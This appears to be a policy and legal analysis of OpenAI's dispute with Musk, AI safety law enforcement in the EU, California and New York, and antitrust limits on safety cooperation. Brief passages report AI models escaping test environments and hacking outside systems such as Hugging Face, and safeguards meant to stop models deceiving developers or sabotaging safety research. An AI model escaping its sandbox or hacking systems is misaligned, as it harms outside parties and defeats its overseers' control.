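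The most revealing testimony concerned November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within days. Sutskever testified before the trial that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He conceded that he had relied heavily on Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and had not checked some of the claims himself. Jurors later heard from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had fired Altman. Molo also obtained Brockman's journal from OpenAI's early days and confronted him with an entry about how "morally bankrupt" it would be to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

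This matters for safety because the nonprofit board was supposed to be the safeguard, and it cannot supervise releases if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it. Reporters had already uncovered most of the dispute, and the lawsuit added sworn testimony and a few striking documents. Toner had said in a 2024 interview that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes several times. In a 2025 book about Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman had told the board that a safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4, and that Toner found it had approved only one. OpenAI says an outside law firm reviewed the firing and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of its products.

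The public learned much less from the trial about how OpenAI tests its models, because the jury had to decide about promises, money and dates. One of Musk's expert witnesses was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about advanced AI, but Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the danger to humanity's survival was outside the scope of the trial.

The judge also let jurors hear questions about Musk's own company, xAI, because his financial interests affected his credibility, but she refused to hold a "mini-trial" about it. Asked whether xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models, Musk first called it a general practice among AI companies, then answered "Partly." Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained to Congress that Chinese developers were doing the same thing.

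### What it cost OpenAI

The suit took up a lot of OpenAI's leaders' time. Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified, and lawyers had questioned many others under oath before the trial. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026), the case had hung over the company for more than two years and threatened both its restructuring and its plans to go public.

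There is little sign that the legal fight slowed OpenAI down. Investors valued it at $157 billion in October 2024 and $852 billion by the time of the verdict. It is also unclear whether slowing OpenAI would have made it safer. The time executives lost might have come out of safety work or out of product launches, which some safety advocates would have liked to see delayed. I would treat any claim about the effect on safety research as a guess.

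### The subpoenas

The clearest harm was to people outside the case. Parties to an American lawsuit can send outsiders subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents. In the summer and fall of 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises.

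OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or Meta was secretly behind its critics. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had entered the case by filing a brief on Musk's side, and that it was reasonable to ask who funded it. Companies sometimes use others to object on their behalf, as Holly did with the Texas farmers, and Musk had donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. OpenAI's countersuit accused Musk of a wider campaign against it, so evidence that he had coordinated with its critics would have been relevant.

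OpenAI's requests went well beyond funding. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy served him at home during dinner, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. He said that he handed over no documents and that Musk did not fund Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for his group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the restructuring. The Midas Project had not taken part in Musk's suit. Johnston also said that insurers refused to cover the group afterwards.

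Kwon replied that the requests were an ordinary part of litigation and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

It was fair for OpenAI to ask Encode and the Future of Life Institute about their funding, but its demands about legislation and journalists are very hard to justify. Those demands would worry any small group that depends on confidential conversations with employees of AI companies. These employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders when a safety process fails. Musk did not choose the targets, but without his lawsuit OpenAI would have had no power to make these demands.

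### Did it hurt the argument that a rival made it?

Many people dismissed the case as a commercial quarrel. Gonzalez Rogers called it "billionaires vs. billionaires," and Savitt told the jury that it was too late "to gin up something to harm a competitor" (Time, 2026). Musk's $97.4 billion bid made the case easier to dismiss, because it was awkward for him to say he wanted to save a charity he had also tried to buy. On April 30 his lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the door to potentially damaging evidence about the bid, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*.

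But the officials who mattered most judged the arguments against the restructuring separately from Musk. Bonta refused to join Musk's lawsuit but still negotiated over the conversion. Gonzalez Rogers recognized the public's interest in the charitable assets even though she doubted Musk's standing. Being associated with Musk did more damage to groups like Encode, which had to spend time denying that it worked for him.

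The fight also left open whether an AI company that raises money by promising to put safety first can be held to that promise. Musk said he was appealing because the outcome would create "a precedent to loot charities," but a finding that one donor sued too late creates no such precedent. A donor who had sued in 2019 or 2020 might have obtained a ruling. Future donors will at least know to put their conditions in writing and to sue promptly.

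In April 2026, shortly before the trial in Musk's lawsuit against it, OpenAI followed Meta in appealing to state attorneys general, asking Bonta and Jennings to investigate Musk and his associates for anticompetitive conduct. Their offices are also responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and an investigation of Musk would take some of their limited staff time.

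## Could companies use AI safety rules to hold back rivals?

OpenAI's request that two attorneys general investigate Musk was about competition. A company could also report that a rival's AI is dangerous, and officials would find that complaint harder to ignore. The company's potential gain depends on who may enforce the safety laws.

### Who may complain in Europe

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, the products built on them. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models behind it are general-purpose models. A competitor's rights depend on whether its complaint is about a model or a system.

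Almost anyone can complain about an AI system. Under Article 85, reproduced in *Remedies and penalties*, any person or company with grounds to suspect a violation may write to the authority that supervises the product, and the authority must take the complaint into account. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* confirms that companies have this right. The Commission's AI Office handles complaints about the systems that it alone supervises. These include AI inside the largest online platforms and most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026). A rival could therefore complain to the AI Office about ChatGPT.

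A company could not use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to complain about a rival's model, because the tool excludes violations of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model developers. Those articles matter most for preventing a catastrophe, since they require developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

Article 89 covers those duties, but it lets only "downstream providers", companies that build a product on a model, complain. The definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* applies "regardless of whether the AI model is provided by themselves". Read literally, this would let Google complain about OpenAI's models because Google builds products on its own models. The Commission's complaints tool describes the Article 89 route more narrowly, as one for companies whose product contains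 another provider's model.

Even on the narrow reading, many competitors qualify, because AI companies often sell to one another. Perplexity, for example, competes with ChatGPT and also offers its subscribers OpenAI's models. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the complainant must sign a form, show that it qualifies and explain the violation in enough detail for officials to assess it. The Commission promises to examine the information and to tell complainants if the matter is outside its remit. Complainants in competition cases have much stronger rights, because they can demand a reasoned decision and challenge it in court.

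A successful complaint could still hurt the accused company. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and PPC Land calls a complaint "the cheapest way to start a process that expensive." But the accused company can see the file, which the Commission keeps for ten years after closing the case, and a complainant that depends on its rival's model might lose access to it. In 2025 Anthropic cut off most access to its models for Windsurf, a maker of coding software, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. That case involved no regulatory complaint, but it shows how quickly a supplier can act against a customer it sees as a rival.

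### Who may enforce the American laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether they are following the plan. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which a court can impose in a case "brought only by the Attorney General."

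A competitor can write to the attorney general like anyone else. Members of the public can also report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' own reports but need not review the public's. The definition of an incident is narrow. A model that escapes its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack by a model generally counts only if it results from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

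In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, did not cover the hack. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to toughen it. Tougher rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, but OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to ask after such an incident.

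California Attorney General Rob Bonta did not need a rival to bring him a case against OpenAI. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also calls OpenAI's safety claims deceptive.

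New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In November, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Private parties cannot sue under it, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

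| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it | What a competitor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systems | Mostly in force | The Commission or national authorities | Complain |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | The Commission | Complain if it builds on the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | California's attorney general | Report an incident or write to the attorney general |
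| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | New York's attorney general, and a new state office for some violations | Write to the attorney general |

California's unfair competition law may let companies sue rivals that break their own AI safety plans. The law, under which Epic won its one claim against Apple, lets a business that has lost money sue over almost any unlawful practice. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court let a private plaintiff use it against a supermarket chain that sold cigarettes to minors, although the ban on such sales gave private parties no right to sue. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty, but the act also preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law." A competitor could therefore argue that it may ask a judge to order a developer to follow its own safety plan. The developer would answer that lawmakers wanted only the attorney general to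 enforce those plans. Both arguments are reasonable, and the competitor could not collect damages even if it won.

### Suing over a safety claim

A company can already sue an American rival for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. It must show that the rival made a false or misleading statement of fact in its advertising, that the statement would matter to buyers, and that it harmed the plaintiff's sales or reputation. Deceived customers cannot sue under this law. The Supreme Court set out who can sue in its 2014 decision in Lexmark v. Static Control. A judge can order the rival to stop the advertising, award the plaintiff the rival's profits, and raise the plaintiff's damages to as much as three times its proven loss.

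The Court decided a second case that year, POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola, which matters more for regulated products. POM, which sold pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a drink that had "Pomegranate Blueberry" in large letters on its label but contained only 0.3 percent pomegranate juice and 0.2 percent blueberry juice. Coca-Cola argued that POM could not sue because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulated juice labels. The justices unanimously disagreed, reasoning that competitors' knowledge of unfair practices "may be far more immediate and accurate" than that of regulators, so competitors' lawsuits complement regulators' enforcement. POM still lost in 2016, more than seven years after it sued, when a jury found that the label had not misled buyers.

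An AI company's defense that a safety regulator already supervises its claims would therefore be weak, especially if the regulator works for a state, because state law cannot override a federal right to sue. The wording of the claim would matter much more:

| A rival's claim | Prospects of a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| "The safest AI assistant" | Poor. Judges treat vague boasts as opinion |
| "Refuses 99 percent of requests for help with weapons" | Best. The plaintiff can run the test itself |
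| "We test every model for dangerous abilities before release" | Uncertain. The proof is in the rival's files |
| A technical report's conclusion that a model would give attackers little help | Poor, if the report describes its data honestly |

The last row is based on a 2013 case in which one maker of lung drugs for premature babies sued another over a journal article. A federal appeals court in New York threw the case out, holding that conclusions drawn from accurately described data on a disputed scientific question are closer to opinion than to fact. A safety plan that a company publishes because SB 53 requires it may not count as advertising, though a sales page that repeats the plan's promises would.

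The claim must also matter to customers. A bank choosing a coding agent cares whether the agent stays inside the systems it is supposed to work on. It may care much less whether the developer tested the agent's ability to help make biological weapons. False-advertising suits are therefore better suited to claims about everyday reliability than to claims about the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

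State officials face fewer of these obstacles. In its suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's law against deceptive practices, for example, Florida doesn't have to prove that it lost sales. The suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

A rival's lawsuit over a safety claim could do some good. If it survived a motion to dismiss, discovery might bring out test results that the defendant had kept private. The plaintiff would have to be confident about its own advertising, because the defendant could countersue over it. But if such suits became common, lawyers would advise companies to publish as little about safety as the law allows, and outsiders would lose information that companies now publish voluntarily.

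### What drug companies did with safety complaints

The best-documented example of companies raising safety doubts about competitors comes from the American drug industry. To get FDA approval for a generic, a cheaper copy of an existing drug, a company must show that the copy has the same active ingredient and reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. Anyone may file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to demand more tests or refuse approval. Makers of brand-name drugs file many of these petitions because they lose most of a drug's sales soon after generics arrive.

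In *Citizen Petitions* (2016), the law professor Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti studied more than a hundred petitions, filed between 2011 and 2015, that could affect a pending generic drug. Brand-name companies filed about nine in ten, and the FDA denied 92 percent of all the petitions. About four in ten arrived in the last months before a patent or other exclusive right expired, when a generic was about to enter the market, and the FDA denied nearly all of those. It often answered a petition within weeks of approving the generic, or on the same day.

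The timing of the brand-name companies' petitions suggests self-interest, because a firm sincerely worried about a copy's safety would have little reason to wait until its own monopoly was ending. The denial rate is weaker evidence, because the FDA has sometimes run out of time and denied petitions without deciding the scientific question. Self-interested petitions can also point to a real problem. In 2005 the maker of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL asked for tougher tests of generic versions. The FDA rejected most of the request and approved copies the next year. In 2012 it announced that one of those copies did not work the same way as the original.

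In 2017 the FTC sued Shire ViroPharma over Vancocin, an antibiotic for a dangerous gut infection. The FTC alleged that ViroPharma had made 43 filings with the FDA and started three court cases between 2006 and 2012 to keep generic versions off the market. It said this cost patients and insurers hundreds of millions of dollars. The FDA rejected ViroPharma's arguments in April 2012 and approved generics the same day.

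The FTC's case was dismissed without a ruling on whether the filings were a sham, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019. The statute the FTC used lets it sue when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, but ViroPharma had stopped filing five years before the suit. A long series of petitions, the kind of pattern the Supreme Court warned about in the California trucking case, can therefore go unpunished if the authorities act too late.

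Congress had already tried to reduce the abuse in 2007. Under its changes:

- The FDA may not delay a generic because of a petition unless a delay is necessary to protect public health.
- It must answer within 180 days, which Congress shortened to 150 in 2012.
- The petitioner must certify that it has included unfavorable information, and disclose when it learned the key facts and who is paying for the petition.
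- The FDA can reject a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or legal issue on its face.

The FDA has since reported that petitions delayed only a handful of approvals. But every petition in Carrier and Minniti's study came after these changes, so the companies evidently still thought petitions worth filing. If a drug earns its maker $2 million a day until generics arrive, a 5 percent chance of a three-day delay is enough to cover the cost of a $300,000 petition. The FDA has seldom if ever used its power to reject a petition immediately, probably because a company with good scientists can nearly always raise an issue that looks valid.

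### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drug petitions work because a generic cannot be sold until the FDA approves it. None of the AI laws above requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. A complaint about a new model would usually arrive when customers were already using it, and the developer could keep selling it during an investigation. California's fines are also small. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's sales.

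Drug patent expiry dates are public, so a competitor knows when to file, but AI companies release models every few months with little warning. A generic copies a drug that patients have taken for years, whereas a new AI model can do things that no earlier model could. A rival's warning about a new model is therefore more likely to be right than a warning about a generic.

Abuse would also be easier in AI because safety is harder to test. The FDA has established methods for testing whether a copy of a drug matches the original, so it can reject a weak petition with some confidence. Nobody has an equally reliable test of whether an AI model will deceive its developer or help an attacker. If lawmakers required approval before release, a competitor could delay a model by raising doubts that officials could not quickly settle. When American developers warn about the weak safeguards of cheaper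 Chinese models, it is already hard to separate commercial motives from real concern.

### A complaint from a watchdog

People with no competing product can make the same kind of complaint. In February 2026 the Midas Project, one of the groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The dispute was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It was the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published safety plan called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

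OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the wording of its plan was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

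OpenAI's concession makes the complaint look reasonable but does not prove a violation. The Midas Project needed only public documents to make its case, which SB 53 was supposed to make possible. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, pointed out that the law mostly requires companies to follow a plan they choose themselves and be honest about it.

A competitor such as Anthropic could have sent Bonta the same letter with better evidence, because its engineers know how to measure how long a model can work alone. But Anthropic also sells coding tools, so OpenAI could have dismissed the letter as an attempt to win customers. The Midas Project had no sales to gain, but it was not neutral either, because it had a quarrel with OpenAI over the subpoena. A small group also cannot check much beyond what a company publishes, so it would not notice if the company privately ignored a well-written plan.

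### Rules that discourage abuse

The most useful lesson from the drug industry is that a complaint should not automatically stop a product. If officials must find a specific danger before ordering a delay, a competitor gains little from raising vague doubts. However, a dangerous model may stay on sale while officials look for proof. This is much worse when the product is a model that could help with a biological weapon than when it is a slightly weak pill.

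A deadline for the regulator to decide complaints keeps a weak one from hanging over a company for years, as can happen in Brussels. But a flood of complaints would then push aside the regulator's own investigations, letting competitors decide how officials spend their time. Staff who run out of time may also reject a sound complaint unread. A deadline for filing, such as 60 days after the complainant learns the facts, would expose companies that hold back concerns until a rival's launch. But it would also punish a customer that hesitated to complain because it depended on the model.

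Lawmakers could require complainants to sign a statement, like the one Congress introduced in 2007, that discloses unfavorable facts and who is funding them. If Encode and the Midas Project had filed such statements, OpenAI would have had less excuse to demand their records to find out who was funding them. But people with the most to lose would then stay silent. The EU therefore lets employees and others who work with AI companies report anonymously through a separate tool, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general. Neither protects a small company that complains about its own supplier.

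If officials publish their reasons for rejecting a complaint, readers can see which companies keep filing bad ones, and a careless regulator has to defend its choices. But explanations take time to write and could describe a weakness that attackers might use. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, partly because of that security risk. Officials could publish a summary once the developer has fixed the problem, but by then the accusation may have harmed the developer.

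California and New York let only public officials seek penalties under their AI safety laws, so a rival can't use those laws to force a settlement or search a competitor's files. But the public then depends on a few elected officials with limited staff, who may be busy, timid or eager for publicity. As a compromise, lawmakers could let competitors sue for a court order but not for money. Competitors would then have less reason to bring weak cases, though a company could still sue mainly to distract its rival.

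## Does the fear of antitrust lawsuits stop AI companies from cooperating on safety?

AI companies don't need a regulator to warn one another about dangers, agree on safety tests, or promise to slow down together. But agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, and some companies say they don't know how much cooperation the law allows. Lawfare, a legal publication, cites a statement by Anthropic that clearer antitrust rules would help AI companies decide whether they can work together on safety standards.

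### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade." Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds "per se," without considering any justification, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause in AI development looks like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

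Suppose two companies each make $400 million a year in profit from their chatbots, and a better model would cost either of them $100 million. A company that builds the model alone takes $200 million from the other, so it ends up with $500 million and its competitor with $200 million. If both build it, neither wins customers from the other and each makes $300 million. Without an agreement, both will build it. If they agree that neither will, each makes $400 million and customers go without the better model.

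The agreement is profitable whether or not the new model is dangerous, so a judge can't conclude from the companies' enthusiasm that safety is their reason for it. With the same numbers, a company that really is worried would also want an agreement, because holding back alone would cost it $100 million. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Felstead notes that none did, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

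A court might not consider safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a safety test, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies.

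Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. In Felstead's analysis, the legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and large if the companies sign a contract with one another. The risk would be somewhere in between if each company signed a separate contract with a shared auditor. But a pause needs firm commitments, checks and penalties to work, and a plaintiff could use all of these to prove an illegal agreement.

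### What companies may do together

Most other safety cooperation is much less risky:

| Joint activity | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about attacks or dangerous model behavior | Low risk | Low risk |
| Sharing future prices or release plans | High risk | High risk |
| Writing common safety tests | Usually legal if the process is open and fair | Usually legal on similar conditions |
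| Doing safety research together | Usually legal, with extra protection for companies that register | Usually legal, with an automatic exemption for smaller companies |
| Asking the government for rules | Protected | Generally legal |
| Agreeing to pause | Possibly illegal per se | Probably illegal unless the companies can justify it |

Setting safety standards requires care because companies have used them against competitors. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires, learned that an association might approve plastic conduit in its widely used electrical code. They argued that plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire, and they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by four votes. Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, sued under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court sided with it in 1988. The steel companies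 could not claim the antitrust immunity that covers petitions to the government because the association was a private body.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for companies that do research together. Congress passed it in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and to organizations that write standards. Judges must apply the rule of reason to research ventures that qualify. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a winning plaintiff receives only its actual loss instead of three times that amount.

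AI developers could use this law to test models together, but it wouldn't cover a promise not to train their next models, because it excludes most agreements that restrict the members' other research. Its protection for standards covers the organization that writes them, not the companies that take part.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts agreements that bring progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave some competition. Companies must judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. Joint research between competitors is automatically exempt if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, which may not help the companies that dominate the chatbot market.

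Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & antitrust*, examined fourteen forms of AI cooperation and concluded that several could violate Article 101. The forms range from sharing "windfall" profits to helping a competitor in order to end a dangerous race. OpenAI promised the latter in its 2018 charter, which says it will stop competing with another safety-minded project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. If two leading developers did this, they would end the competition between them, which is hard to defend unless the danger is severe and no milder measure would work.

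Hua and Belfield wrote before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field worried about a race between chatbots. Felstead similarly concludes that under American law, the antitrust risk depends on how companies design their cooperation and is highest when they promise one another to hold back.

### When car makers cooperated on pollution

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The car makers had been sharing patents on pollution controls since the 1950s and presented this as a joint effort against smog. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete, so that no company would install a device before the others were ready. In 1964 the car makers told California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 model year. That summer the state approved four devices from independent suppliers,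 and the car makers soon said they could install their own for the 1966 model year.

The companies settled the case that autumn with a consent decree, which a court approves and can enforce. They admitted nothing, but promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls. Because there was no trial, most of the government's evidence stayed out of public view.

The car makers' agreement delayed the safety equipment, whereas a pause in AI development would delay the dangerous product. The closer parallel in AI would be a common testing standard that each company promised not to exceed. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission also told the three companies which parts of their technical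 cooperation were acceptable, such as a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank.

A 2019 case made the danger of enforcement clear. That July, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California to keep reducing their cars' emissions while the Trump administration prepared to weaken the national standards. Trump attacked the deal on Twitter in August, and within days the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies. John Elias, a career lawyer in the Antitrust Division, later told Congress that its leaders had ordered the investigation the day after Trump's tweets. The department closed the investigation in February 2020 without bringing charges.

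The legal theory was weak because the companies had been negotiating with a state government. Makan Delrahim, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued correctly that good intentions do not excuse collusion, but that does not show the companies colluded. Reporters had described Mercedes-Benz as likely to join the deal, but it stayed out, possibly for reasons unrelated to the investigation. The four companies went ahead, and in 2020 they and Volvo signed binding agreements with California. Officials who dislike a safety agreement can start an investigation without having to prove anything first, and even one that finds nothing can leave companies uncertain for months.

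### Customers sue over the slowdown

The first lawsuit over "pacing the frontier" came from customers, not rivals. On September 18, 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California on behalf of all paying subscribers. They want treble damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

Six days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for industry-wide limits on the speed of AI progress. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that, according to the plaintiffs, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also cite a working group of company representatives that they say had been meeting since July.

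Subscription prices did not rise, but the plaintiffs argue that customers pay for a stream of better models, so slower progress at the same price is a hidden price increase. They call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge." If competition would have made a $20 subscription worth $22, the customer loses $2 a month. Tripled damages for a year would be $72 per subscriber, or $720 million for ten million subscribers.

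The theory is reasonable, but the case has serious weaknesses:

- **No harm yet.** The plaintiffs concede that a slowdown agreed in September could not yet have affected the models on sale.
- **No clear agreement.** Executives who endorse an essay are stating an opinion, which is not the same as promising to delay a product. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents.
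- **Protected speech.** Much of what the executives wanted was government action, and asking for that is legal. The plaintiffs say they don't object to it.
- **Damages.** An economist would have to estimate how good a model would have been if the companies had not slowed down.

The claim does not fail just because Amodei's essay was public. The Supreme Court held in 1939 that companies can join a conspiracy by knowingly going along with an invitation, without meeting to agree on it. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had offered a competitor a truce on prices during a conference call with investors. A judge could find that the essay was also an invitation, but would still have to decide what, if anything, the other companies had accepted.

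According to Stan, the plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. This is one of their weaker arguments, because a careful company would also ask for permission if it were unsure what the law allowed. If judges accepted this argument, lawyers would advise companies not to request waivers.

When Levine last reported on the case in October, the companies had received the complaint but had not yet answered it. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for December 23.

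A rival would find this suit harder to bring. If the four companies slowed down, a rival outside the agreement could catch up, and the antitrust injury rule bars a company from suing over a cartel that helps it. The rival would have a much better claim if the companies used a joint safety standard to keep its product off the market, as happened to Indian Head.

In November several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued most of the same companies for nearly the opposite reason. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking California law and describes AI agents that escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems. The nonprofits are asking for a court order. If they got one, the companies would be taking precautions because a judge required them to, and subscribers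 would have difficulty arguing that this was a conspiracy.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem. He wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' talks but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

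Congress had been considering more modest measures. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would let AI companies share information about threats. Senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill at one point, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But by September the politics had become harder, with Senator Josh Hawley saying there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

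The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests can be consistent. Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop at a certain danger level would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A company that expects no such law soon might reasonably want an exemption in the meantime.

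David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has made the most pointed accusation. According to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*, he called the law that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, outlined in November 2026 "regulatory capture," meaning that companies bend regulation to serve themselves. Sacks had said much the same about Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators inside the labs and require a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. It was fuller than his June proposal, which called for mandatory testing and for the government to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics of the June proposal would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

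Rules can protect large companies. If testing costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of that on testing, while a company with $500 million spends 10 percent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also objects that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race. A pause would tend to preserve the leader's position, at least against competitors that obeyed it.

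But the accusation shows only that Anthropic could benefit, which would also be true if the danger were real. Trump undercut it when he wrote that strong regulation would drive the AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy," since companies do not usually lobby for rules that would ruin them. The size of the companies that a rule covers is better evidence, and the main duties in California's SB 53 do not apply to the start-ups that a company trying to keep out competitors would want to burden.

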